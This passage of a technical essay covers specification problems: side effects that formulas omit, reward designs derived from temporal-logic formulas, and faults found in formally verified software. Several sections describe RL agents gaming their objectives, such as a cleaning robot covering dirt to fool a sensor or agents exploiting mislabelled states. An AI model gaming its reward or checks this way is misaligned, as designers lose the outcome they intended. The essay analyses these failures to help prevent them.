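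Researchers who describe actions in logic have long faced a related difficulty, called the frame problem, which is that nobody can list everything an action leaves unchanged. To predict the result of moving a box, for example, a program needs to know where the box ends up and also that the walls keep their colour and the lights stay on. Symbolic planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, usually get around this by assuming that anything an action's description doesn't mention stays the same. Their goals include no such assumption, so a plan for reaching the kitchen counts as a solution if the robot ends up there, whatever has happened to the rest of the house.

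When one person sends another to the kitchen, both assume that everything else should stay as it was. This rule is hard to write down for a robot because it has so many exceptions, such as that the robot is allowed to open doors and use up its battery. The qualification problem is a similar difficulty, because no list of the conditions under which an action works is ever complete. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives it as one reason why models of the real world are always incomplete. Another is the ramification problem, the difficulty of listing an action's indirect effects.

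### Ten routes and a vase

Suppose ten routes to the kitchen are equally short, and four of them go through a narrow corridor where the robot will knock over a vase. All ten satisfy F kitchen, so the objective ranks them equally. A robot that chooses among them at random knocks over the vase on 40% of runs and still satisfies the formula with probability 1.

Now suppose the route through the corridor takes 10 steps and every other route takes 11. The formula still accepts them all, but most training methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 given only when the formula is satisfied is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 on the corridor route and 0.99¹¹ = 0.895 on any other, so an agent that learns well will take the corridor and break the vase on every run.

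The author can add a clause:

F kitchen ∧ G ¬vase_broken

This protects the vase, provided the labelling function can detect a broken one. Planning researchers call a condition like *vase_broken* an avoid condition. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) developed ways for a planner to recognise early that it can no longer prevent such a condition from becoming true.

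However, the clause protects nothing else. Six of the ten equally short routes are outside the corridor. If three of those six cross a pale rug that the robot's wheels make dirty, the robot dirties the rug on 30% of runs before the author adds the clause, and on 50% afterwards, because it then chooses among only six routes. The clause reduces the share of runs with some damage from 70% to 50%, but it makes damage to the rug more likely.

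### Plans that leave other goals within reach

A designer can try to discourage side effects in general instead of naming each harm. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) tested this on symbolic planners, which represent the world as a set of facts and a goal as facts that must be true at the end. A side effect is any change that the goal didn't require.

One planning method limits side effects by looking for the plan that changes the fewest facts. Each plan that reaches the goal gets a penalty of 1 for every other fact it has changed, and the method picks the plan with the lowest total. A second method starts from a list of goals that other agents might have, and penalizes a plan for each goal that an agent could not achieve after it.

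In the paper's main example, a robot truck must reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may need to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. An ordinary planner sent it straight to the factory, which changed 17 facts and blocked all three goals. Minimising change reduced this to 13 facts, but the plan still blocked all three goals. The method that protects goals produced a plan that blocked only one.

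Klassen and colleagues tried ten different problems, apart from two enlarged copies of one of them. In six, neither the ordinary plan nor the plan with the fewest changes blocked any of the listed goals. The other four gave these results:

| Problem | Goals listed | Blocked by ordinary plan | Blocked by plan with fewest changes | Blocked by goal-protecting plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
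| Floor tiles, version a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles, version c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage, version c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In version a of the floor-tile problem, minimising change reduced side effects from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Counting changes is therefore an unreliable way to measure harm. Protecting goals worked better, although planning for the truck took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

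The method can protect only the goals on its list. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may even disrupt unlisted goals to protect the listed ones. The planner also can't avoid a harm that its model has no way to represent, and hand-built planning models often have no symbol for details such as whether a vase is broken.

### Agents that count the cost to others

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning with hand-crafted rewards. It adds other agents' rewards, weighted by a "caring coefficient" α, to the learning agent's own.

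In one experiment, two agents move around a grid at the same time. Each has to make a box in a factory and then leave, but they share a single key to the factory. When the learning agent gives no weight to the other's score (α = 0), it makes its box and leaves with the key. It scores −24, and the other agent, which can't finish its task, scores −123. Returning the key would lower the learning agent's score by 1 point and raise the other's by 90, so it should return the key whenever α is greater than 1/90, or about 0.011. When α is greater than 1, the learning agent lets the other use the key first, which lowers its own score by a further 8 points and raises the other's by the same amount.

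A large weight can also cause problems. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points when anyone walks through. When the weight on the owner's reward is α = 1, the learning agent takes a longer path. When α = 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

The designer also needs to know what the other agents value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the designer has this information and leave open how to get it. They also warn that an agent may have an incentive never to finish its task if the penalty for its effect on others comes when it finishes.

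### Harms that the model cannot represent

People sometimes discover a side effect only after they start using a robot. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' main example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly, but its designers never modelled what happens to a rug when the box slides over it.

The first remedy is to have people give feedback on the robot's actions. The robot learns a penalty from this feedback and plans again, but still puts its original task first. A number called the slack limits how much task performance it may give up to reduce harm. Software can calculate the smallest slack that avoids the harm completely by comparing the best plan overall with the best plan that uses no harmful action. In the simulated problems where the harm could be avoided completely, this slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

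With 500 queries, feedback that rejected every harmful action greatly reduced harm. More lenient feedback, which rejected only severe harm, did not teach the robot about mild harm. Demonstrations of the task did not always help, because they contained no information about places the demonstrator never went.

Feedback worked poorly when the robot's description of its situation left out the type of floor. A person would reject pushing the box on the rug and approve pushing it on bare floor, but the robot's description would be the same in both cases. A formula has the same limitation, because it cannot forbid crossing a rug unless one of its propositions describes the rug.

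Their second remedy is to change the room. A simulated designer watched sample runs and chose from 24 modifications, such as removing the rug or covering it with a protective sheet. After at most five sample runs, it found a modification that avoided the harm without changing the robot's policy. This would suit a robot with a fixed formula, since neither the formula nor the labelling function has to change, but someone still has to notice the dirty rug.

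### Automatic refinement

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that revises a specification when an agent fails to learn from it. It works on tasks made up of steps, each of which requires the agent to reach one region while staying out of others. If the agent's success rate on a step is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec tries up to four kinds of change:

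- It shrinks the target region or enlarges the forbidden one.
- It adds a waypoint.
- It restricts where the step may begin.
- It adds a detour through another region that the specification already mentions.

Every run that satisfies the revised specification also satisfies the original.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested these changes on a simulated robot in a grid of nine rooms. When part of the goal region was a trap, excluding that part raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Forbidding a narrow passage where the robot often failed raised it from 30% to 75%, and adding a waypoint on a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated grids of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to between 50% and 60%. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from, so it could not help when the training algorithm spread its exploration over all the steps at once and the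 agent never completed some of them.

These results are useful, but they address a different problem from omitted constraints. Ambadkar and colleagues call a specification "under-specified" when it gives an agent too little guidance to learn the task. AutoSpec revises a step only when the agent often fails it. The robot that breaks the vase satisfies F kitchen on every run, so AutoSpec would not change its formula.

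Automatic refinement could make such harm more frequent. Suppose the formula is F kitchen ∧ G ¬stairs, and the only route that avoids the vase passes a staircase, where the robot sometimes falls. AutoSpec might respond by adding the area around the staircase to the forbidden region. The robot would then go past the vase every time, and it would be more likely to satisfy the formula.

### A cleaning robot that covers the dirt

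To measure how well a remedy works, Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, made the objective differ from the designer's intent. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five floor with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The objective is to raise this count, but the designer wants the dirt in the bin.

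Osei trained one agent on the sensor's count for 500 episodes. It ended up covering two pieces of dirt and delivering none. A second agent also received a penalty of 2 for each piece it covered or was still carrying at the end. It trained for 800 episodes and learned partly from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. Its final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Both agents finished with the same sensor count, 23 out of a possible 24.

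Osei also proves an exact relationship for this environment:

rise in sensor count = pieces delivered + penalised events

It holds because the robot has covered, delivered or kept hold of every piece of dirt that the sensor no longer counts. If a designer allowed at most K penalised events, the number of deliveries would therefore be at least the rise in the count minus K.

This guarantee depends on the penalties covering every possible exploit. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, it could raise the count without making a delivery or incurring a penalty. Osei could penalise every exploit because she had designed the environment and knew them all, but someone writing an ordinary specification doesn't have that knowledge.

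The experiment is also weaker evidence than its summary suggests. Osei writes that the second agent's policy neither covers dirt nor abandons it. But the reported totals include one penalised event and no covering, so the robot must have finished while still holding a piece of dirt. The first agent's totals are also inconsistent. With a bin and four dirty cells, the count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 is a rise of 3, but the paper reports a rise of 2.

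The effect of the penalty is also hard to separate from that of the demonstrations. In an earlier version, the training software gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. The penalty may therefore discourage covering without teaching the robot to deliver. Both agents trained on a single layout, and the reported comparison uses one final run of each.

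### The same gap in hand-crafted rewards

The experiments confirm that hand-crafted rewards omit constraints too. Osei's robot and the agent that walked off with the key both learned from such rewards, and neither reward included what the designer cared about. Restating Osei's objective as *F all_clean* would change nothing if *all_clean* came from the same sensor.

A hand-crafted reward may do more damage if it penalizes the agent for each step, since a preference for speed can raise the rate of broken vases from 40% to 100%. But discounting has the same effect on an agent that learns from a formula.

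Hand-crafted rewards have a clearer advantage when the designer knows about the harms but the robot can't avoid them all. Suppose every route to the kitchen either breaks the vase or dirties the rug. A formula that forbids both has a satisfaction probability of 0 under every policy, so the robot has no reason to prefer dirtying the rug. Subtracting 10 from the reward for breaking the vase and 5 for dirtying the rug gives it one. Saisubramanian and colleagues saw a similar effect with feedback. When harm was unavoidable, the robot did worse with feedback that rejected all harmful actions alike, because it couldn't tell mild harm from severe harm.

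A person who watches a run can sometimes catch a harm that no one had foreseen, such as a broken vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method by Shah and colleagues that infers people's preferences from the state of the environment before the robot acts. For example, an intact vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over.

### Whether repairs converge on the intent

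A general penalty on change can prevent harms that nobody has listed, but a stronger penalty doesn't necessarily make a robot behave more as its designer wants. The simplest version penalises any difference from the initial state. Klassen and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues, who called this a "very naive approach" because the agent would also resist changes other people make. An office robot with such a penalty might put back every chair someone moved.

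Other methods penalise an agent only for reducing its own ability to do things later. This would discourage it from breaking a vase it couldn't repair. But Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents no longer can.

Even when the penalty takes everyone into account, the designer has to decide how to combine their interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this with several agents who take turns playing with a doll. If the first agent maximises the others' average reward, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximises the reward of whoever is worst off, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any agent faces is as short as possible. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it puts the doll back where it was. All three rules are reasonable, and the designer's intent may not determine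 which is right.

In principle, adding a clause after each failure eventually excludes every unwanted trace, as long as there are finitely many possible traces and each new clause rejects at least one unwanted trace and no wanted ones. The office-cleaning formula accepts 496 of the 1,024 traces of a five-step day, so fewer than 496 repairs would be enough. But some unwanted runs, such as those in which the robot throws away someone's papers, have the same labels as wanted ones. To exclude only the unwanted runs, the author needs a new proposition, which raises the number of possible traces to 8⁵ = 32,768.

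The author can repair only the failures that someone notices. A harm that occurs on 40% of runs has a 99% chance of appearing within the first ten, so the early clauses can remove a lot of damage. Rare harms are much harder to find. Suppose a formula omits 20 constraints, and the robot violates each one independently on one run in 1,000. Each violation has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in 100 test runs, so about 18 of the 20 constraints will still be missing after the tests. New clauses can also change how often the remaining harms occur, as they did with the rug.

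A designer can instead forbid the robot from changing anything without permission. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe such a method by Zhang and colleagues. The robot first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about, and if there isn't one, it asks a person which of them it may change. Forgetting to mention the vase then leads to an unnecessary detour or question instead of a broken vase. But the robot can protect or ask about only the features in its model, so a vase that the model leaves out is still at risk.

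## Errors introduced when a formula is turned into a training reward

During training, the agent optimises a reward that software computes from the formula and from sensor labels. If this reward ranks policies differently from the formula, or if a label is wrong, the agent can earn a high reward on runs that the formula's author would reject, even when the formula describes exactly what the author wants.

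A sparse acceptance reward avoids the ranking problem for tasks of a fixed length, because its average is the satisfaction probability. But some tasks never end, and agents often learn slowly from a single number at the end of a long run. Researchers have therefore developed other rewards, but for some, the policy that earns the most reward doesn't maximise the satisfaction probability.

### Automaton rewards for endless tasks

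An endless run has no last step at which to reward the agent, so researchers translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the run's progress. They then reward the agent when the automaton makes certain transitions.

An early method by Sadigh and colleagues used a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of "good" and "bad" sets of transitions. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The designer chooses a pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every policy that maximises the reward will also do so, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

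Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample. An agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. It has to settle permanently in either of the two neighbouring cells, g₀ or g₁, and never enter the opposite corner, b:

(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b

At each step the agent can stay or move. A move takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The agent should move once and then stay wherever it lands, which satisfies the formula on every run.

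The automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, but the reward uses only one of them. Under the reward for g₀, staying in g₁ is no better than entering b. An agent that lands in g₁ therefore does best to move again, in the hope of getting back to the start and from there to g₀. If p is 1/2, its chance x of eventually reaching g₀ is given by

x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x

so x = 2/3. On the other third of runs, the agent enters b. The reward for g₁ leads to the same failure rate, and raising the penalty doesn't help.

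Hahn and colleagues also show that this kind of reward can fail when the automaton has only one pair and no bad transitions. The reward depends on how often the agent takes good transitions, whereas the formula only requires that it never stops taking them. Suppose one policy takes a good transition every ten steps on every run, and another takes one at every step on half of its runs and none on the rest. The first policy always satisfies the formula but earns an average reward of 0.1 per step, while the second earns 0.5 and satisfies the formula on only half of its runs.

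Hahn and colleagues' own method uses a Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions that a run must take infinitely often. At each accepting transition, with probability 1 − ζ, training ends the run and gives the agent a reward of 1. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions is certain to receive the reward eventually, and gains nothing by taking them more often. They prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

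How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose one policy takes ten accepting transitions and then none, so it never satisfies the formula. With ζ = 0.9, it earns 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 on average. Another policy satisfies the formula on 60% of its runs and takes no accepting transitions on the others, so it earns 0.6, and training favours the policy that always fails. With ζ = 0.99, the failing policy earns only 0.10 and the ranking is right. The proof gives a sufficient condition, (1 − ζ)f < δ, where f is the largest number of accepting transitions that any policy takes on average before its long-run behaviour is settled, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. Here f is 10 and δ is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.94 is safe, but a designer who doesn't know the environment can't calculate this threshold.

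If some policy can satisfy the formula every time, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. In practice, a low value can lead the learning algorithm to a wrong choice. Hahn and colleagues tested a choice between two routes. One had accepting transitions all the way along but none at the end, and the other had them only at the end, where they recurred forever. With a low ζ, the algorithm gave both routes the same value after 20,000 training runs of 80 steps each, and choosing between them at random satisfied the formula half the time. With ζ closer to 1, the algorithm chose the correct route.

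Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, point out that with a high ζ the agent receives its rewards very late and so needs long training runs. They propose a version based on discounting to overcome this. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates formulas into long-run average rewards and proves that the translation preserves the best policies. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes turning the acceptance condition of a Rabin automaton into a reward as difficult, if not impossible, and uses a Büchi automaton instead.

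There are therefore now rewards whose best policies are also best for the formula, which solves this problem in theory. However, the 2024 guarantee is that an agent learns such a policy in the limit, so its policy after a fixed amount of training may still be bad.

### Averages of robustness

Robustness gives an agent more to learn from than a yes-or-no verdict. Li, Vasile and Belta calculate it from the smallest parts of the formula upwards:

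- For a predicate f(s) < c, robustness is c − f(s). If a robot has to be within 2 metres of its dock, it scores 0.5 at a distance of 1.5 metres and −1 at 3 metres.
- For "and", it is the minimum of the two parts' robustness.
- For "eventually", it is the maximum over the steps of the run.

A single run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative, but training maximises the average robustness over many runs.

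Suppose the task is F(distance < 2). Policy A gets to 1.9 metres from the dock on every run and never any closer. Policy B gets to 1 metre on 90% of runs, but never closer than 3 metres on the other 10%.

Policy A: 0.1

Policy B: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Training favours B over A, even though B violates the formula on one run in ten and A never does. B would still score higher if it failed on 44% of its runs.

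The designer can reduce this problem by capping the reward for success. With a cap of 0.1, A still scores 0.1, but B scores 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01. This works if some policy reaches the cap on every run. If every policy fails sometimes, the size of the failures can still distort the ranking. With a cap close to 0, a policy that fails by 0.1 on 20% of runs scores about −0.02, and one that fails by 1 on 5% of runs scores about −0.05, so training favours the policy that fails four times as often.

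Adalat and Belardinelli add a rule for safety requirements. Once a run violates one, the agent receives a fixed reward of zero or less at every later step, but it keeps what it earned before the violation. Suppose a cautious policy earns 0.5 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 50. A reckless policy earns 0.9 at each of the first 80 steps, then violates the requirement and earns nothing more, for a total of 72. A penalty of 1 for each of the remaining 20 steps would lower that total to 52, which is still more than 50, so the designer needs a larger penalty.

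How a training algorithm processes rewards can also favour risky policies. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* weights each run by e^(βR), where R is the run's reward and β is a number the designer chooses. This is harmless when R is 0 or 1, because the average weight then rises and falls with the satisfaction probability. But in the paper, R can also be the number of times a run satisfies the specification. With β = 1, a policy that satisfies it three times on every run has an average weight of about 20. A policy that satisfies it five times on half of its runs and never on the rest has an average weight of about 75, although it satisfies the specification only 2.5 times per run on average.

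### The scale of each part

Taking the minimum also makes robustness sensitive to units, which is why Li, Vasile and Belta had to rescale their gripper readings. A mismatch of scales can even reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a robot arm must at some step be within 0.2 metres of its target with its gripper closed, which means a reading below 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. One policy always closes the gripper but never gets closer than 0.5 metres, so its robustness is −0.3 and it never satisfies the formula. Another succeeds with a margin of 0.1 on 98% of runs, but on the other 2% it leaves the gripper at 40, which gives a robustness of 10 − 40 = −30. Its average is

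0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × (−30) = −0.50

The policy that always fails therefore gets the higher score. If the designer divides the gripper readings and their threshold by 100, the second policy's average rises to 0.09 and the ranking becomes correct. The formula accepts the same runs in either unit, so checking the formula would not reveal this error.

Li, Vasile and Belta left automatic rescaling to future work. Adalat and Belardinelli require every label to be a number between 0 and 1, which gives the parts a common range. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to decide how many centimetres from the target should count as 0.5.

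### Rewards for wrong labels

Every reward computed from a formula depends on the labelling function, so an agent can earn reward by finding a situation where that function wrongly judges a proposition true. Suppose a robot has to reach its dock in an office with 200 locations, and its classifier mistakes 1% of the other locations, or about two, for the dock. If training teaches the robot to go to the nearest apparent dock, and each of the three is equally likely to be nearest, it will go to a false dock on about two-thirds of tasks.

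*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on a fixed set of labelled runs, and a reward machine computes the agent's rewards from the classifier's output. The system reliably produced the requested behaviour in a grid world with images and in a simulated robotics task. Learned labels therefore don't always lead to gaming, but the agent has no incentive to avoid states that the classifier mislabels.

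Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied how agents behave when they are unsure of the labels. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In another, an agent has to fetch a package without running a red light, and its camera only faces forwards. In the third, it has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done, and it can't see the kitchen from outside. The agents used one of three methods to estimate their progress:

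| Method | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the likeliest label | Digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Does the chores |
| Treat each reading as independent | Digs repeatedly in the same place | Waits for green | Wanders around outside |
| Allow for links between readings | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

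The agent that reversed couldn't see the light. The light was red less than half the time, so its most likely label was always "not red".

Treating readings as independent caused a different error. The robot gave one pyrite cell a 30% chance of containing gold. After k digs there, it put its chance of having found gold at 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 97% after ten digs, although digging again in the same cell revealed nothing new. Similarly, each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the agent counted every step outside the kitchen as another one-in-three chance that the chore was done. After ten steps, it was 98% sure that each chore was done.

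These agents were mistaken, but they weren't gaming their reward. Li, Chen and colleagues calculated rewards from the true labels during training, so digging up pyrite earned nothing.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) instead calculate rewards from the agent's beliefs. The reward at each step is the rise in the estimated probability of success minus the rise in the estimated probability of failure. Without discounting, these rewards add up to roughly the final estimate of success minus the final estimate of failure. Their method treats successive readings as independent when it updates the estimates. By this calculation, a robot that dug ten times in the pyrite cell and then went to the depot would earn about 0.97 for a worthless load.

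This exploit works only if the sensor makes the same mistake every time. If the noise in each reading is independent, repeated readings are real evidence and justify the high estimate. Parac and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, their method performed about as well as methods that used handcrafted reward machines. Their method also receives reliable information about whether each run reached its goal, and it learns a new reward machine when the estimates disagree too much with that information. This could reveal false successes, but a new reward machine doesn't correct the sensor's errors.

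In principle, an agent can't gain by seeking out misleading readings if its estimate of success is always the true probability given everything it has observed, because its average reward then equals its real chance of success. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that, of their three methods, only the one that allows for links between readings can always produce correct estimates when the agent sees just part of its environment. But that method needs an accurate model for the particular task, and they warn that there may be too little data on rare events to train one. Better estimates therefore reduce this kind of gaming in practice but can't be relied on to prevent it.

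### The same errors in hand-crafted rewards

Wrong labels also affect hand-crafted rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task among its ordinary examples of reward hacking. But isolated errors can do more damage to a formula. If a sensor has an independent 1% chance at each step of falsely reporting that the robot is at the dock, F docked ("the robot eventually docks") will be falsely true in 63% of 100-step runs. With the same errors, a reward of 1 for each step at the dock would give an average of only 1 point out of 100.

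Averaging and scale cause similar trouble in hand-written rewards and in rewards derived from formulas. A hand-written reward equal to the negative of the robot's closest distance to the dock gives policy A −1.9 and policy B −1.2, so it also favours B, which sometimes fails. Choosing a scale for each part of a formula is much like choosing weights in a hand-written reward. Rabin automata are specific to logic-based methods, but a designer who writes a reward for each good event will also favour frequent success on some runs over reliable success on all of them.

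The designer can still use the formula to check the policy after training. If they run policy B 100 times and evaluate F(distance < 2) on each trace, they should find about ten violations, however high the average reward was. This check can reveal an unsuitable automaton reward, average or scale. It can reveal a false dock only if the designer gets the labels from a source other than the sensor that gave the false reading.

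## Specification errors in formally verified software

When an agent trained on a formula behaves badly, the cause may be the formula, the reward or poor learning. Formally verified software is easier to diagnose because its developers have proved that the program satisfies its specification on every run. Any remaining fault must come from the specification or from an assumption of the proof.

### What a proof covers

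Suppose a specification requires a program to return a list in ascending order. A test tries the program on particular lists, whereas a proof covers every possible list, and a program verifier checks each step of the proof. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list is never out of order. To rule out that program, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

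Even with both clauses, the proof covers only the source code. A compiler still has to translate that code, an operating system has to supply the input, and a processor has to carry out the instructions. The trusted computing base is everything that a proof relies on but does not check. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification in this base, along with the verifier, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware.

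An office robot trained on a formula depends on a similar base, which includes its labelling function and the program that evaluates the formula.

### Four searches for faults

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its developers had proved that the copies stay consistent. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code, ran the systems with simulated network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs. Most were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system so that it can send messages and save files.

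Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with randomly generated programs. Each program had only one correct result, so if two compilers produced different results, at least one of them was wrong. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved large parts of it correct. Six of its errors came from the unverified front end, which reads the C code, and two from an incomplete formal description of a processor. CompCert also crashed on a handful of programs.

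A more recent search covered lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent ran about 105.8 million tests on it in 19 hours. The article describes first removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. The agent found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs, and a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. Lean (2026) released a fix for the runtime in April.

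*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a security firm in a public dispute with Cryspen, but his most important claims are about code that anyone can read.

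| Software | Unverified code | Specifications and proofs | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert, excluding crashes (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Of these 39 faults, 27 were in unverified code and 8 in specifications or proofs. The totals are only a rough guide, because the searches used different methods and looked for different things, but unverified code had more faults than specifications and proofs in every row. The problem was more often a proof that relied on a false assumption about neighbouring code than a mistaken specification.

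### False assumptions about neighbouring code

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that the guarantee holds when the network meets the proof's assumption, and they suggested ways to make the real network meet it. Their reply is correct, but the guarantee does not protect users' data when the assumption is false.

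A proof can also leave out a resource that the program needs. In Verdi, a function that the developers had generated from verified code crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes a similar pattern over a longer period. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, reviews nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. He and his colleagues twice found errors in its specifications. Users more commonly found bugs in the library's 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan also admits that he introduced a bug in libcrux, in fallback code that never ran on the machines he tested.

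For the office robot, the labelling function is the main counterpart of this neighbouring code. If the pattern carries over, a designer who proves properties of the robot's formula should expect more trouble from the vision system than from the formula. The comparison is loose because programmers can usually state exactly what a file system should do, but nobody can do that for an image classifier.

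### Specifications that asked for too little

IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to discard duplicate requests, although its code did discard them. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and a server that carries out both copies may, for example, add 1 to a counter twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification.

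The developers replied that they already knew this. They said the consistency property they had proved doesn't require each request to be carried out only once, and that the application can remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect the stronger guarantee. As with a robot's specification, whether a clause was missing depends on what the person who wrote the specification intended.

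The specification bug in Chapar was simpler. An example program was supposed to check that whenever a user can see a post announcing a photo, the photo is there too. Instead, it checked for the post again, at a point where the post was certain to exist, so the check could never fail, just as a clause can't be violated if its trigger never occurs.

One of the main theorems about lean-zip states that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original data. The theorem is correct and useful, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without making any file smaller. The developers also proved other properties, and Lean reports that the program passed zlib's test suite.

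Gaps can also arise between two proofs that are each correct. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the device and the network agree on a fresh key through a four-message handshake. According to Vanhoef's (2017) slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, researchers had proved that this key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. Yet Vanhoef and Piessens, in the paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, found a serious attack on the handshake, which was then 14 years old. An attacker replays the third message, and the device reinstalls the same key and restarts the counter it uses for encryption.

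To encrypt a message m, the device uses the key and the counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, s, and combines the two bit by bit. After a restart, it encrypts a second message with the same s. Combining the two encrypted messages then cancels the stream:

(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Here ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Anyone who can guess m₁ can read m₂. The attacker never learns the key, so the attack is consistent with the proof that the key stays secret. The encryption is secure only if the counter never repeats under the same key, and the handshake's proof did not require a device to install each key only once. Researchers have since built a formal model in which attackers can exploit repeated counters. The attack works in that model when countermeasures are left out, so formal methods could represent the problem once somebody knew to include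 it.

### Specifications that asked for the wrong thing

In two of the libcrux errors, the specification was wrong and the code was right. Bhargavan had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code, and that he would be interested to hear of one. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method, meant to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key.

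One error was in a formula for restoring compressed numbers. To restore y from d bits, the standard divides 3329y by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and rounding down:

⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 where it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. The 1664 belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3329. As a result, the specification gave 312 instead of 208 for d = 4 and y = 1, and 832 instead of 0 for d = 1 and y = 0.

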